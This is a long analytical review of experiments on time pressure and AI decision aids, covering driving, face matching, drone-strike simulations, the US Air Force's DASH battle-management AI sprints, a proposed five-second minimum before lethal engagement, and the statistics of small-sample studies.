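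Zhang and colleagues judged the decisions by values that other people had put on them. In a survey, 315 people had rated each combination of suggestion and decision from −10 to 10. Avoiding a collision when the car advised it scored 5.57, and ignoring that advice scored −3.96. If the car advised driving on, avoiding anyway scored 0.25 and driving on scored 2.77. A decision's value is the average of two ratings, weighted by the chance that the car is right. When a 90 per cent accurate car advises avoiding, the two options compare like this:

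- avoid: 0.9 × 5.57 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 5.04
- drive on: 0.9 × (−3.96) + 0.1 × 2.77 = −3.29

The researchers then measured how far people's choices fell short of the best possible total. The shortfall was 24.4 per cent with a 2.5-second limit, 38.4 per cent at 1.5 seconds and 48.8 per cent at half a second. It was 15.4 per cent in a separate study without a time limit, in which 54 people took 3.5 seconds on average.

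One driver described the strategy at the shortest limits: "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." This fits the collision task, where the stakes were highest and people followed the car's advice significantly more at half a second than at the longer limits. In the other two tasks, they instead became more cautious, more often staying behind the slow vehicle or taking the longer route.

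The published ratings make the result harder to interpret. With a 90 per cent accurate car, they make following the suggestion the best choice in all three tasks, so a larger shortfall must mean that people went against the car more often. Following it more in the collision task should have reduced the shortfall there. Either caution in the other two tasks caused the whole increase, or the two measures are inconsistent. The design also seems to have paired each suggestion with one right and one wrong outcome, which would make the car right half the time, but drivers got no feedback and had only its stated accuracy to go on.

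### A slope or a cliff

In the driving results, performance worsened with each cut in time and did not collapse below a certain point, so there is no clear threshold just above which a regulator could set a limit. The shortfall grew by 9 points between the unhurried study and the 2.5-second limit, by 14 more when the limit fell to 1.5 seconds, and by about 10 more when it fell to half a second. The first of these comparisons involves different people and a mix of stated accuracies.

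In face matching, accuracy falls more gradually at first, then faster as the deadline shortens. People working alone lost about 0.4 points for each second cut between ten and five seconds, and about 0.9 for each second cut between five and two. When they had the system's verdict, they lost almost nothing between ten seconds and five. An older face-matching study that Hua and colleagues cite found a sharper drop. Accuracy was near 90 per cent whether people had two seconds or no limit, but about 60 per cent when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second.

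*Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (2025) also found a progressive decline. People searched for a letter T among Ls twice in a row, without an aid, and time pressure hurt the second search more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to threat tempo, in which each contact uses up some of the time and attention that the next one needs.

Performance therefore mostly declines gradually as deadlines shorten, and the point at which more time stops helping depends on the task. Two seconds was enough for the easy faces, while drivers needed about three and a half to choose between two announced options. The alien puzzles took more than a minute. Averages can also hide sharp drops in individual performance. If one operator's performance collapses at two seconds, another's at four and a third's at six, the group's average declines smoothly, and a time limit based on that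 average will be too short for the slowest operator.

### Four seconds to order a drone strike

Salatino and colleagues came closest to testing this on soldiers. They had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators, with 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after the participants had read the scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where attacking was clearly right, 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent of dilemmas, where attacking would endanger civilians and holding back would endanger allied troops.

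Salatino and colleagues report that only the type of scenario affected the decision to attack. Participants felt less responsible with the AI (69 against 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and slightly less so with four seconds (71 against 73). The researchers take this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible and still make the same choice. They do not report how often the AI was wrong, how often people followed it, or how many scenarios ran out of time. An attack was clearly wrong when there was no enemy or when the risk to civilians outweighed the military benefit, which is close to the conditions a rule of engagement might set. A count of those attacks at each time limit would have been a rare measurement of rule compliance under time pressure, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

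The civilian results most likely to hold for weapons are the directions of the effects: less time makes unaided people less accurate, a good aid reduces the loss, and people tend to stick with advice that comes first. The sizes of the effects will not carry over, because weapons operators have training that most of these volunteers lacked and their targets try to deceive them. Threats are also rarer, since half of the bags contained a weapon, whereas most tracks on a ship's radar are harmless. The baggage figures imply that if only five bags in 100 had held a weapon, about 73 per cent of the alarms would have been false with ten seconds and about 80 per cent with five. Rosbach and colleagues add that their countdown was artificial, because pathologists are usually short of time when cases pile up. Crews in a raid are likewise short of time when targets pile up.

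### A minimum time before firing

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would cover decisions about people and platforms such as ships and vehicles, but not systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it.

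The figure comes from two kinds of study. Research on drivers who take back control from automated cars suggests that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that the picture keeps improving until about seven. This fits the driving experiment above reasonably well. The upper end comes from combat identification research in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification worse, which matches the Bryant and Smith experiment with the out-of-date map. But those delays made the information old, whereas a decision window gives a person longer to look at current information, so the finding is no reason to think that ten seconds of thought would do harm.

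A five-second minimum looks generous for a single glance but short for anything else. In Kaza's experiment, working through the decision tree for one radar track took about 12 seconds, and a ship's crew may have to send several radio warnings before it fires. Five seconds also looks short in ARI's own example, the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado by a Patriot battery. The operator had less than ten seconds, and Viteznik concedes that a five-second minimum would not have fixed the problem.

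As worded, the rule might also allow a weapon with a human on the loop to wait five seconds and fire unless somebody objected, even if nobody had used that time to check. More time may also not help people tell good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Participants chose their own pace, so hard questions may explain part of this result. If the pattern holds, extra time makes people rely less on the aid, which helps when they are better than the aid and hurts when they are worse.

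The main objection is that a delay gives the advantage to an opponent whose systems fire at machine speed, and Viteznik names China and Russia. How serious this is depends on the target. A crew has three minutes against a Mach 3 missile detected 100 nautical miles away, and a five-second delay would use less than 3 per cent of that time. If the ship first detects the missile at 12 miles, the same delay would use nearly a quarter of the time left, so the proposal needs its exclusions and waivers.

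A five-second minimum review would barely slow planned strikes. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that US forces sent munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, and five seconds on each comes to less than three hours of one person's time. The minimum would also protect very little in planned strikes, because a reviewer could satisfy the rule in five seconds while checking hardly anything. It would help most in cases between planned strikes and immediate threats, for example when an AI system flags a vehicle as hostile but the vehicle poses no immediate danger to anyone.

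Other proposals require specific checks instead of a minimum time. A bill that three members of the House of Representatives introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Unlike a fixed minimum, the time for such a check can vary with the difficulty of the target. But the check could become a formality when there are many targets, and an opponent might gain more from an open-ended check than from a five-second pause. Another bill, by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Defense Department determine under which conditions AI improves or degrades its operators' performance. If that work included timing trained crews during the required checks, it would give lawmakers a better basis for a minimum time than studies of drivers.

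## The US Air Force's battle-management trials of 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has been timing trained crews with and without AI since April 2025, when it held the first Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre or a radar plane. The Air Force held three sprints in 2025 and a larger trial in May 2026, and reported a further sprint in September. The operators were serving military personnel, the software was current, and the problems were much closer to real work than labelling symbols on a screen. But the published results are a few averages in press releases and interviews, without sample sizes or variances.

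Before the first sprint, the Air Force asked industry for software that would bring "faster tempo and improved decision quality", in a notice reprinted by SAM Daily (2025). Tempo here means how fast one's own side decides, as distinct from threat tempo, which the enemy largely controls.

### How a sprint works

The team that leads the series has broken command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each 2025 sprint dealt with one function from this scheme. Crews first ran a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home stations, as a baseline. The developers watched, wrote software and tested it in 45-minute simulations, often with battle managers sitting next to them. Crews then faced similar but not identical problems with the new tools.

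- *April 2025.* Four companies and a team of Air Force coders worked with US and Canadian battle managers. The software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for each object in the battle, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it.
- *July 2025.* Six companies and one military team built software that ranked the available weapon systems for destroying a given target.
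- *September 2025.* Seven teams took part again, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The software wrote whole courses of action, meaning plans that cover routes, fuel, timing and support. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) published the official results of the first sprint in June. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives those of the second, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, published those of the third.

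| Trial | Published figures on speed | Published figures on quality |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Team's average decision time cut sevenfold | Machine errors "on par with human error"; three times as many valid solutions |
| July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times more options | Accuracy on par with people; one tool's recommendations 70% valid |
| September 2025 | Plans up to 90% faster; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool's plans 97% viable; people's plans 48% viable |
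| May 2026 | One captain's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | None |
| Reported September 2026 | None | None |

### Infrared weapons on a cloudy day

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the sprints, gave a more cautious account of the second one. He told reporters that human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI wrote ten in about eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that the errors were subtle. For example, a tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future, and blamed the errors partly on the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks.

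The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls these hallucinations, the usual word for facts that an AI has made up, but Claude described an omission. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some wrong answers occurred because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A battle manager thinks of the weather without prompting. A reviewer in a hurry may not notice that the plan omits it, because everything the plan does mention can be correct.

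Claude's caution is compatible with the official claim of accuracy "on par" with people, since people also write bad plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said that a single fix to the tool whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time would have raised that share to more than 90 per cent. One fault therefore caused at least two thirds of its errors. Errors with a common cause tend to occur together, so if a commander compares ten options from the same tool, all ten may contain the same mistake.

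### Eight seconds to write, and how long to decide

Estimates of how much faster the AI was in the second sprint vary, and there are at least three. Ohlund said it made recommendations 16 times faster. Comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes gives a factor of 120, and Breaking Defense, which counted plans per second, arrived at 400. All three describe how fast the software produces options, and they leave out the time a person needs to read the plans and choose one.

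Suppose a battle manager needs two minutes to check a plan. The two minutes are invented, but the other times are Claude's.

| What the battle manager checks | Total time | Compared with 16 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and accepts the first plan | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| The first plan | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 7.5 times faster |
| The first three plans | 6 minutes 8 seconds | 2.6 times faster |
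| All ten plans | 20 minutes 8 seconds | Slower |

Halving the time the AI takes to write the plans would save four seconds in every row. When a tool is this fast, nearly all of the remaining time is spent checking the plans, so teams can go much faster only by checking less.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who tried to read all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. In practice the person looks at the top of the list, so the ranking largely determines which solution is chosen. Ranked lists were among the forms of advice that misled people in the targeting experiments of the 2000s. Some of the Air Force tools also gave reasons for their rankings, which one airman said made battle managers more confident, but nobody has published evidence on whether the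 reasons helped anyone find a wrong ranking.

Speed gains were much smaller when people had to finish the task than when the software only had to list options. In the first sprint, the average decision time of people and software together fell sevenfold. Captain Adam Sochia said that in the May 2026 trial, a task that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour took about a fifth or a sixth as long with the tool. Listing options was between 16 and 400 times faster, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

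In the first sprint, the software responded to "more than twice as many dilemmas" as people did without it, a much smaller gain than the sevenfold one in decision time. The scenario may have contained no more dilemmas to solve, or something other than deciding may have taken up the time. It is hard to tell because the published account doesn't define when a decision started or ended.

A five- or sixfold gain would still be very useful for planning a strike or finding a tanker for aircraft low on fuel. It has little bearing on a ship's crew with a missile three minutes away, because the tasks in these trials took 10 minutes to an hour unaided.

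### The best tool against the typical planner

The third sprint produced the most quoted result: 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. Seven teams had built tools, and the Air Force has not published an average for all of them. Choosing the best tool by its score tends to overstate its ability. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and every plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, the best of the seven would score about 91 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck of this size can't explain the 49-point gap, but the winner would probably score lower on a second set of problems.

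Comparing the best tool with ordinary operators makes sense for a buyer, because the Air Force would buy the best tool and issue it to ordinary operators. But Finney said the aim was to show that "the process was better", not that one vendor beat another, and for that purpose the typical tool matters more.

The human operators also worked under handicaps, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*). The organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour to work. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The simulation used unclassified approximations of real equipment data, which differed from what the operators knew. The operators and the software teams all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the operators often forgot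 or misremembered under pressure.

The winning company had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its tool. The "under one minute" that the tools took to write their plans excludes the time people spent on this preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat the work for the crew whenever the data changed. Still, remembering 20 pages perfectly is an advantage. The naval officers in the 1990s simulations also failed largely because they lost track of information, even though they had known their own equipment for years.

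The published accounts do not report who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. GovSignals' *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* lists ten attachments to the second sprint's solicitation, which may include the judging criteria, but the third sprint may have used different criteria. "Viable" is also a pass mark, so it does not distinguish a brilliant plan from a barely workable one.

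A commander who has to carry out one plan needs at least one viable plan, rather than a high percentage of viable ones. If a crew writes three plans and each has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. This assumes that the plans fail independently. The real chance is probably lower, because a crew that misreads the situation is likely to misread it in all three plans. The commander also has to recognise which plan is viable.

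The 97 per cent score is for a machine alone and the 48 per cent score is for people alone, so neither measures how well people do with the tool, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the trials, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working independently. She may be right, but people in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment did worse with a good system's help than the system did alone. People who edit a plan that is already good can make it worse. The result reported for the combined team in the first sprint was for speed.

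The order of the runs was also a problem. Crews worked without AI first, so they had more practice by the time they used the tools. Morrison's team avoided this in the Navy's display test by varying the order. The Air Force put the unaided runs first because developers needed to watch a crew work without AI before they could write any software.

### Tools that changed during the event

The Air Force also wanted the tools to change during the sprint. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the host squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test "expecting to pass", whereas the sprints were experiments meant to find new things. The officers wanted to learn what software to ask for, and an operator's complaint was most useful if a developer could act on it by the next day. They held the events at an unclassified site so more companies and allies could take part,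 and they put the operators under stress because battle managers would face it in a war.

The developers tuned their tools on simulations that resembled the baseline. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the final scores measure only how well the tools handled familiar kinds of problems. A stricter test would freeze the software and give it problems written by people who had never met the developers.

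*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the larger trial in May 2026. Six companies and a military team had been building tools for all three functions since 2025, and the Air Force Research Laboratory connected the tools so that one company's output could feed another's. Members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time. Operators looked for faults in the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them. Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the trial, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the plans in the second week but gave no figures.

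Each tool's accuracy matters more when tools are linked. If three linked tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, make independent errors and nobody corrects them, the result is right about 91 per cent of the time. Ohlund said that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Thirteen such steps would give a right result about 67 per cent of the time. Human checks between steps could raise that figure, but each check takes time.

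In July 2026 Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the May data was continuing and that early trends showed a large gain in speed. The clearest figure from the trial is still Sochia's estimate, which is one officer's comparison of the team's work with its own work a week earlier.

### Checking plans outside one's own field

Military officials agree that a person will make the final decision, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a human in the loop as someone who helps to create the decision, whereas a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and ranked, and "will then just make some final decisions". Under the definitions used for weapons, both people are in the loop, because nothing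 happens until they approve. Ohlund's distinction is still useful because the second person has much less influence on the outcome.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues for beginning with narrow uses of AI, where operators know roughly what the results should look like and can check them. The sprints tested broader uses, where operators are less able to do this. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that the tools suggested space and naval options that would not otherwise have come to mind, but admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators without that training gain the most from the AI's suggestions but are the least able to spot a bad one.

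Operators came to trust the tools as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the third sprint as a sceptic and ended it calling some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This trust seems sensible, because Nguyen expected to fix the remaining fifth. The Air Force could test whether operators do fix it by planting errors in some of the plans and counting how many go uncorrected. If it has run this test, it has not published the results.

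### New rules in the middle of a battle

The published accounts describe only one pace for each trial, so the sprints do not show how decisions change as threat tempo rises. The pace was high, at about 20 problems in an hour, or one every three minutes. An airman who took part in the second sprint put the unaided time for one problem at about 10 minutes, and Claude put it at about 16. At those speeds, a crew working on one problem at a time would have finished four to six in the hour. Without a slower hour on the same problems, we can't tell how much of the gap between people and software came from haste. Nor can we tell whether the operators in the third sprint wrote poor plans because they were short of time or because the problems were new to them.

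In the first sprint, the software had to keep its recommendations within limits such as the rules of engagement, and "permissible" was one of the three things it had to judge. SamSearch's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) reproduces a notice for the second sprint. The measures listed there are the team's missed decisions, speed and accuracy, and the operator's confidence, with no separate count of broken rules. A plan that broke a rule might have counted as an error or as not viable, but the same total would also have included plans that failed for other reasons, such as running out of fuel.

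The sprint reported in September 2026 came closer to testing compliance, because its scenarios included "real-time changes in the rules of engagement", according to Schultz, by then the squadron's commander (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). A Space Force officer led the crew. The sprint was probably the event planned for 13 to 23 July, for which G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) describes software to help position and sustain forces.

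A change of this kind is difficult for a team that works with software. If nobody enters the new rule, the tool will keep recommending what the old rule allowed, much as the earlier tools recommended infrared weapons under cloud. The recommendations will look as good as before, so a busy crew that has come to trust the tool would have to remember the change and check every option against it.

Researchers could measure this by counting, after each change, how many of the tool's recommendations break the new rule and how many of those the crew approves. They could then repeat the scenario at a slower pace to see whether the crew catches more of the violations. The laboratory's software already scored each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. The Air Force's account of the sprint does not include either count.

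## What simulated tasks and small samples can establish

The Air Force has not published how many crews took part in its sprints, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the results might be luck. Most laboratory researchers publish their sample sizes, which are usually small. Eight crews tried the Navy's decision display, and 14 people tested the method for sharing radar tracks between operator and machine. Samples this small can establish some findings but almost certainly not others.

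### Fourteen people and a modest effect

Suppose 14 operators each work at a slow pace and at a fast one. A researcher subtracts each person's fast score from their slow score, then uses a paired test to check whether the average of the 14 differences is further from zero than chance would usually put it. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme in no more than one study out of 20. Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent.

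The effect size is the average difference between each operator's scores at the slower and faster paces, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.8 is an average loss of 8 points at the faster pace. The table gives the smallest true effect that a paired test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

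| People (or crews) | Smallest effect, in standard deviations | The same effect in points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| 36 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 199 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

A two-point loss of accuracy could matter a great deal to a ship, but detecting it reliably takes about 200 people, and few researchers could recruit 200 qualified air-defence officers. Detecting a difference between separate groups is even harder. With two groups of eight crews, as in the Navy's last experiment, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more between crews. Small samples are enough to detect very large effects, such as the gap of nearly seven standard deviations that Kaza and colleagues found between their two ways of handing over tracks.

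Significant results from small studies also overstate the size of an effect. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, a study of fourteen people will produce a significant result only about 28 per cent of the time. The measured effect has to reach about 0.58 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true effect by at least 44 per cent.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated very large numbers of trials comparing two groups of patients to measure how much significant results overstate the true difference. The average overstatement was 13 per cent at 80 per cent power, 41 per cent at 50 per cent power and 78 per cent at 30 per cent power. At 30 per cent power, only about 4 per cent of the significant results in the right direction were within 25 per cent of the true value.

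When samples are small and measurements are noisy, a weak effect can reach statistical significance by luck. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* therefore describes it as a fallacy to assume that an effect must be strong because it shows up in a tiny study.

The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results. Publishing every comparison avoids much of it, and several of the studies of aids and deadlines did report their non-significant results. But abstracts still feature the significant ones, and readers still focus on them. Testing ten independent measures at the 5 per cent level gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even when there are no real effects.

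### Ten pilots and "no significant differences"

A null result can mean very little, as a NASA simulation shows. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a simulation in which ten certified drone pilots supervised four small drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two of them with an automated assistant that scored the risk to the mission and recommended a response. In one type of mission, a single drone's battery began to drain too quickly, and in the other, a change in the weather cut visibility for all four drones.

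The abstract reports no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. With ten people, the study had a good chance of detecting only effects of a full standard deviation or more, so this says little. The counts of what the pilots did are much more informative:

| Event | Acted without the assistant | Acted with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
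| Weather closing in | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eight pilots missed the battery problem without the assistant but dealt with it when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, each of those eight would have been equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8 per cent. For the weather, with five such pilots, it is about 6 per cent. The test was chosen after the data were seen, which is reason to be a little suspicious of it, but the battery result is hard to attribute to luck.

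The average response times obscure the same result. Pilots dealt with the battery in 43 seconds on average when they had the assistant and 77.5 seconds when they did not. The first average comes from five pilots, although all ten acted, and the second from two, because the other eight never reacted. Those eight are the main finding for anyone who wants to know how long a fault goes unnoticed. A better measure is the share of all ten pilots who had acted after 30 seconds, after a minute and so on, because it includes pilots who never act.

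Dulchinos and colleagues call their study exploratory and want more participants in future work. They also suspect that their harder event was not hard enough, since pilots rated the workload about the same for both events. Each mission had one scripted problem, so the study did not vary tempo.

A study can fail to find a difference that exists. With 14 people and a standard deviation of 10 points, a measured difference of exactly zero is still compatible with a true gain or loss of almost 6 points. To show that something makes no difference, researchers would have to state in advance the largest loss that would not matter, then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

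### Sixty clean decisions

Compliance with rules of engagement is harder to measure in a small sample, because serious breaches may be rare. If a crew breaks a rule once in every 100 decisions on average, an experiment that records 60 decisions has about a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of recording no breach.

If the true breach rate is *p* and decisions are independent, the chance of *n* decisions in a row without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 60 decisions, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent. So a crew with no breaches in 60 decisions could still have a true breach rate of up to about 5 per cent.

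Drug-safety researchers use the "rule of three". If nobody in a group of *n* patients suffers a given side effect, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it for samples above 30 and asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. Thoroughness matters in studies of crews too, because some officers in the Navy's simulations reported steps they had not taken, and a researcher who relied on their reports would have undercounted the omissions.

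| Claim a researcher wants to support | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Breach rate below 5% | 59 |
| Breach rate below 1% | 299 |
| Breach rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 decisions if there are no breaches and 473 if there is one. Comparing two paces takes far more, about 2,300 decisions at each pace for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the faster one doubles the breach rate from 1 to 2 per cent. The Navy's 25-minute scenarios held about 12 contacts of interest each. At one decision per contact, 4,600 decisions would take some 380 runs, or 160 hours of simulation, compared with 24 runs in the Navy's baseline test.

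That test still taught the Navy a lot about compliance with rules, because the officers left out half of the actions that the rules required, and 24 runs are enough to measure something that happens half the time. Scoring every required step is therefore the most efficient way to study compliance. The test does not show how often crews shoot down the wrong aircraft, because the officers made only two wrongful engagements in the 24 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from 1 to 27 per cent of runs. Nobody knows whether crews who skip more warnings are also more likely to fire wrongly.

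Experimenters can also create more opportunities to breach the rules of engagement. An aid could recommend a target inside a no-fire area ten times in an hour, and the researchers could count how often the operator approves it. This measures how people respond to a bad recommendation, but it doesn't estimate how many breaches to expect on an ordinary watch, when such recommendations might come once a month.

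### Many decisions, few people and fewer scenarios

The figures for clean decisions assume that decisions are independent. One person's decisions seldom are, because someone who has misunderstood a rule will break it every time it applies. Suppose 300 clean decisions come from five people, and that each person in the wider population either always keeps the rule or always breaks it. The experiment then has five independent observations, and up to 45 per cent of the population could be rule-breakers.

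Decisions by the same person are usually correlated, so they carry less information about operators in general than the same number of independent decisions. A common correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. The 18 volunteers in Kaza's first experiment labelled up to 252 tracks each, or about 4,500 in all. If *ρ* were only 0.05, these would carry about as much information on the error rate of operators in general as 335 independent decisions. The loss is smaller when a researcher compares each person's scores at two paces, because a person's general carelessness affects both.

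In the Navy's last experiment, each crew received a single performance score, so the sample for judging performance was 16 crews, not 96 officers.

Experiments sample scenarios as well as people. All ten NASA pilots faced the same battery failure, so the result is strong evidence about that failure and weaker evidence about faults in general. Testing more pilots on the same failure would not change that. If the harm from a faster pace has a standard deviation of 10 points among people and 10 points among scenarios, and everybody works through every scenario, the standard error of the average harm is √(100 ÷ number of people + 100 ÷ number of scenarios), ignoring the noise in single decisions.

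| People | Scenarios | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 140 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 48 | 3.0 |

Testing ten times as many people improves the estimate about as much as writing four times as many scenarios. An analysis that treats the 12 scenarios as the only ones that matter would report a standard error of 2.7 for the first row, which understates the uncertainty about any other scenario.

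Researchers can account for differences among both people and scenarios with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that treats both as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much the effect varies among each and includes both kinds of variation in the margin of error. It cannot do this well with two or three scenarios, so researchers have to write more before the experiment starts. That takes a lot of work when each scenario lasts half an hour and has to seem realistic to a naval officer.

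### What else changed with the pace

Experimenters cannot change the pace of arrivals alone, because the average number of aircraft on a screen equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays. In the Army's 1985 simulation, the faster pace put 15 aircraft on the screen instead of six. Had Chinnis and colleagues kept the number at six, each aircraft would have had to leave after 24 seconds instead of about a minute. A faster pace therefore brings either more aircraft on the screen or shorter deadlines. To find out which one harms performance, an experimenter has to compare both versions with the same slow condition.

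Difficulty is easier to separate from pace. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that anything else a researcher changes along with a time limit may interact with it, and they recommend crossing the two, so that participants face easy and hard tasks both with and without time pressure. An invented example shows what this adds:

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pictures | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
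| Hard pictures | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |

A study with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find that errors rise from 10 to 40 per cent and might attribute the increase to time pressure. In the full table, time pressure alone adds 5 points, difficulty alone adds 10, and combining them adds another 15. The survey by Horowitz and Kahn had only those two cells, because the rounds with less time also hid part of the aircraft.

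The order of test conditions can make results misleading even when researchers try to control for it. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a strike mission with no help, then with a simple autopilot, then with an AI that offered to take over some of the flying. They then repeated all three in the same order. Average performance was 64 per cent without help, 81 per cent with the autopilot and 89 per cent with the AI. According to the paper, repeating the sequence helps to manage learning effects.

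The order of the flights only partly separates the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Participants flew without help on the first and fourth flights and with the AI on the third and sixth, so they had on average two more flights behind them when they used the AI. If the second round had run in reverse, each condition would have had an average position of 3.5, and steady improvement would have affected every condition equally. Scores for each flight would also help, because a drop in performance on the fourth flight, when the AI was taken away, could not be due to practice. The paper gives only the averages for each condition.

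The paper does not report how many people flew. Nearly all of its averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, which suggests that four people flew each condition twice. If each mission had three targets, as the paper's map indicates, the missed strikes would be eight of 24 without help, three with the autopilot and two with the AI. The AI's advantage over the autopilot would then be a single strike. Paul and colleagues list compliance with the mission's rules, such as staying out of no-fly zones and a neutral country's airspace, among their measures but publish no separate figure for it.

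### Time-outs and missing people

Suppose an operator answers 80 of 100 tracks before time runs out and gets 72 of them right. Accuracy is 90 per cent if the researcher leaves out the unanswered tracks, 72 per cent if they count as errors, and 82 per cent on average if a coin toss decides them. Each figure is honest, but readers who see different ones could draw very different conclusions about the same operator. The simplest solution is to publish three numbers (right, wrong and unanswered) and say what an unanswered track would mean on the system in question.

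Very fast answers are hard to interpret because they may come from someone clicking without looking. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann note that outliers are common in response-time data and that how researchers handle them can change the conclusions. Choosing how to handle them is harder in a time-pressure experiment, because the deadline itself may make people answer too fast.

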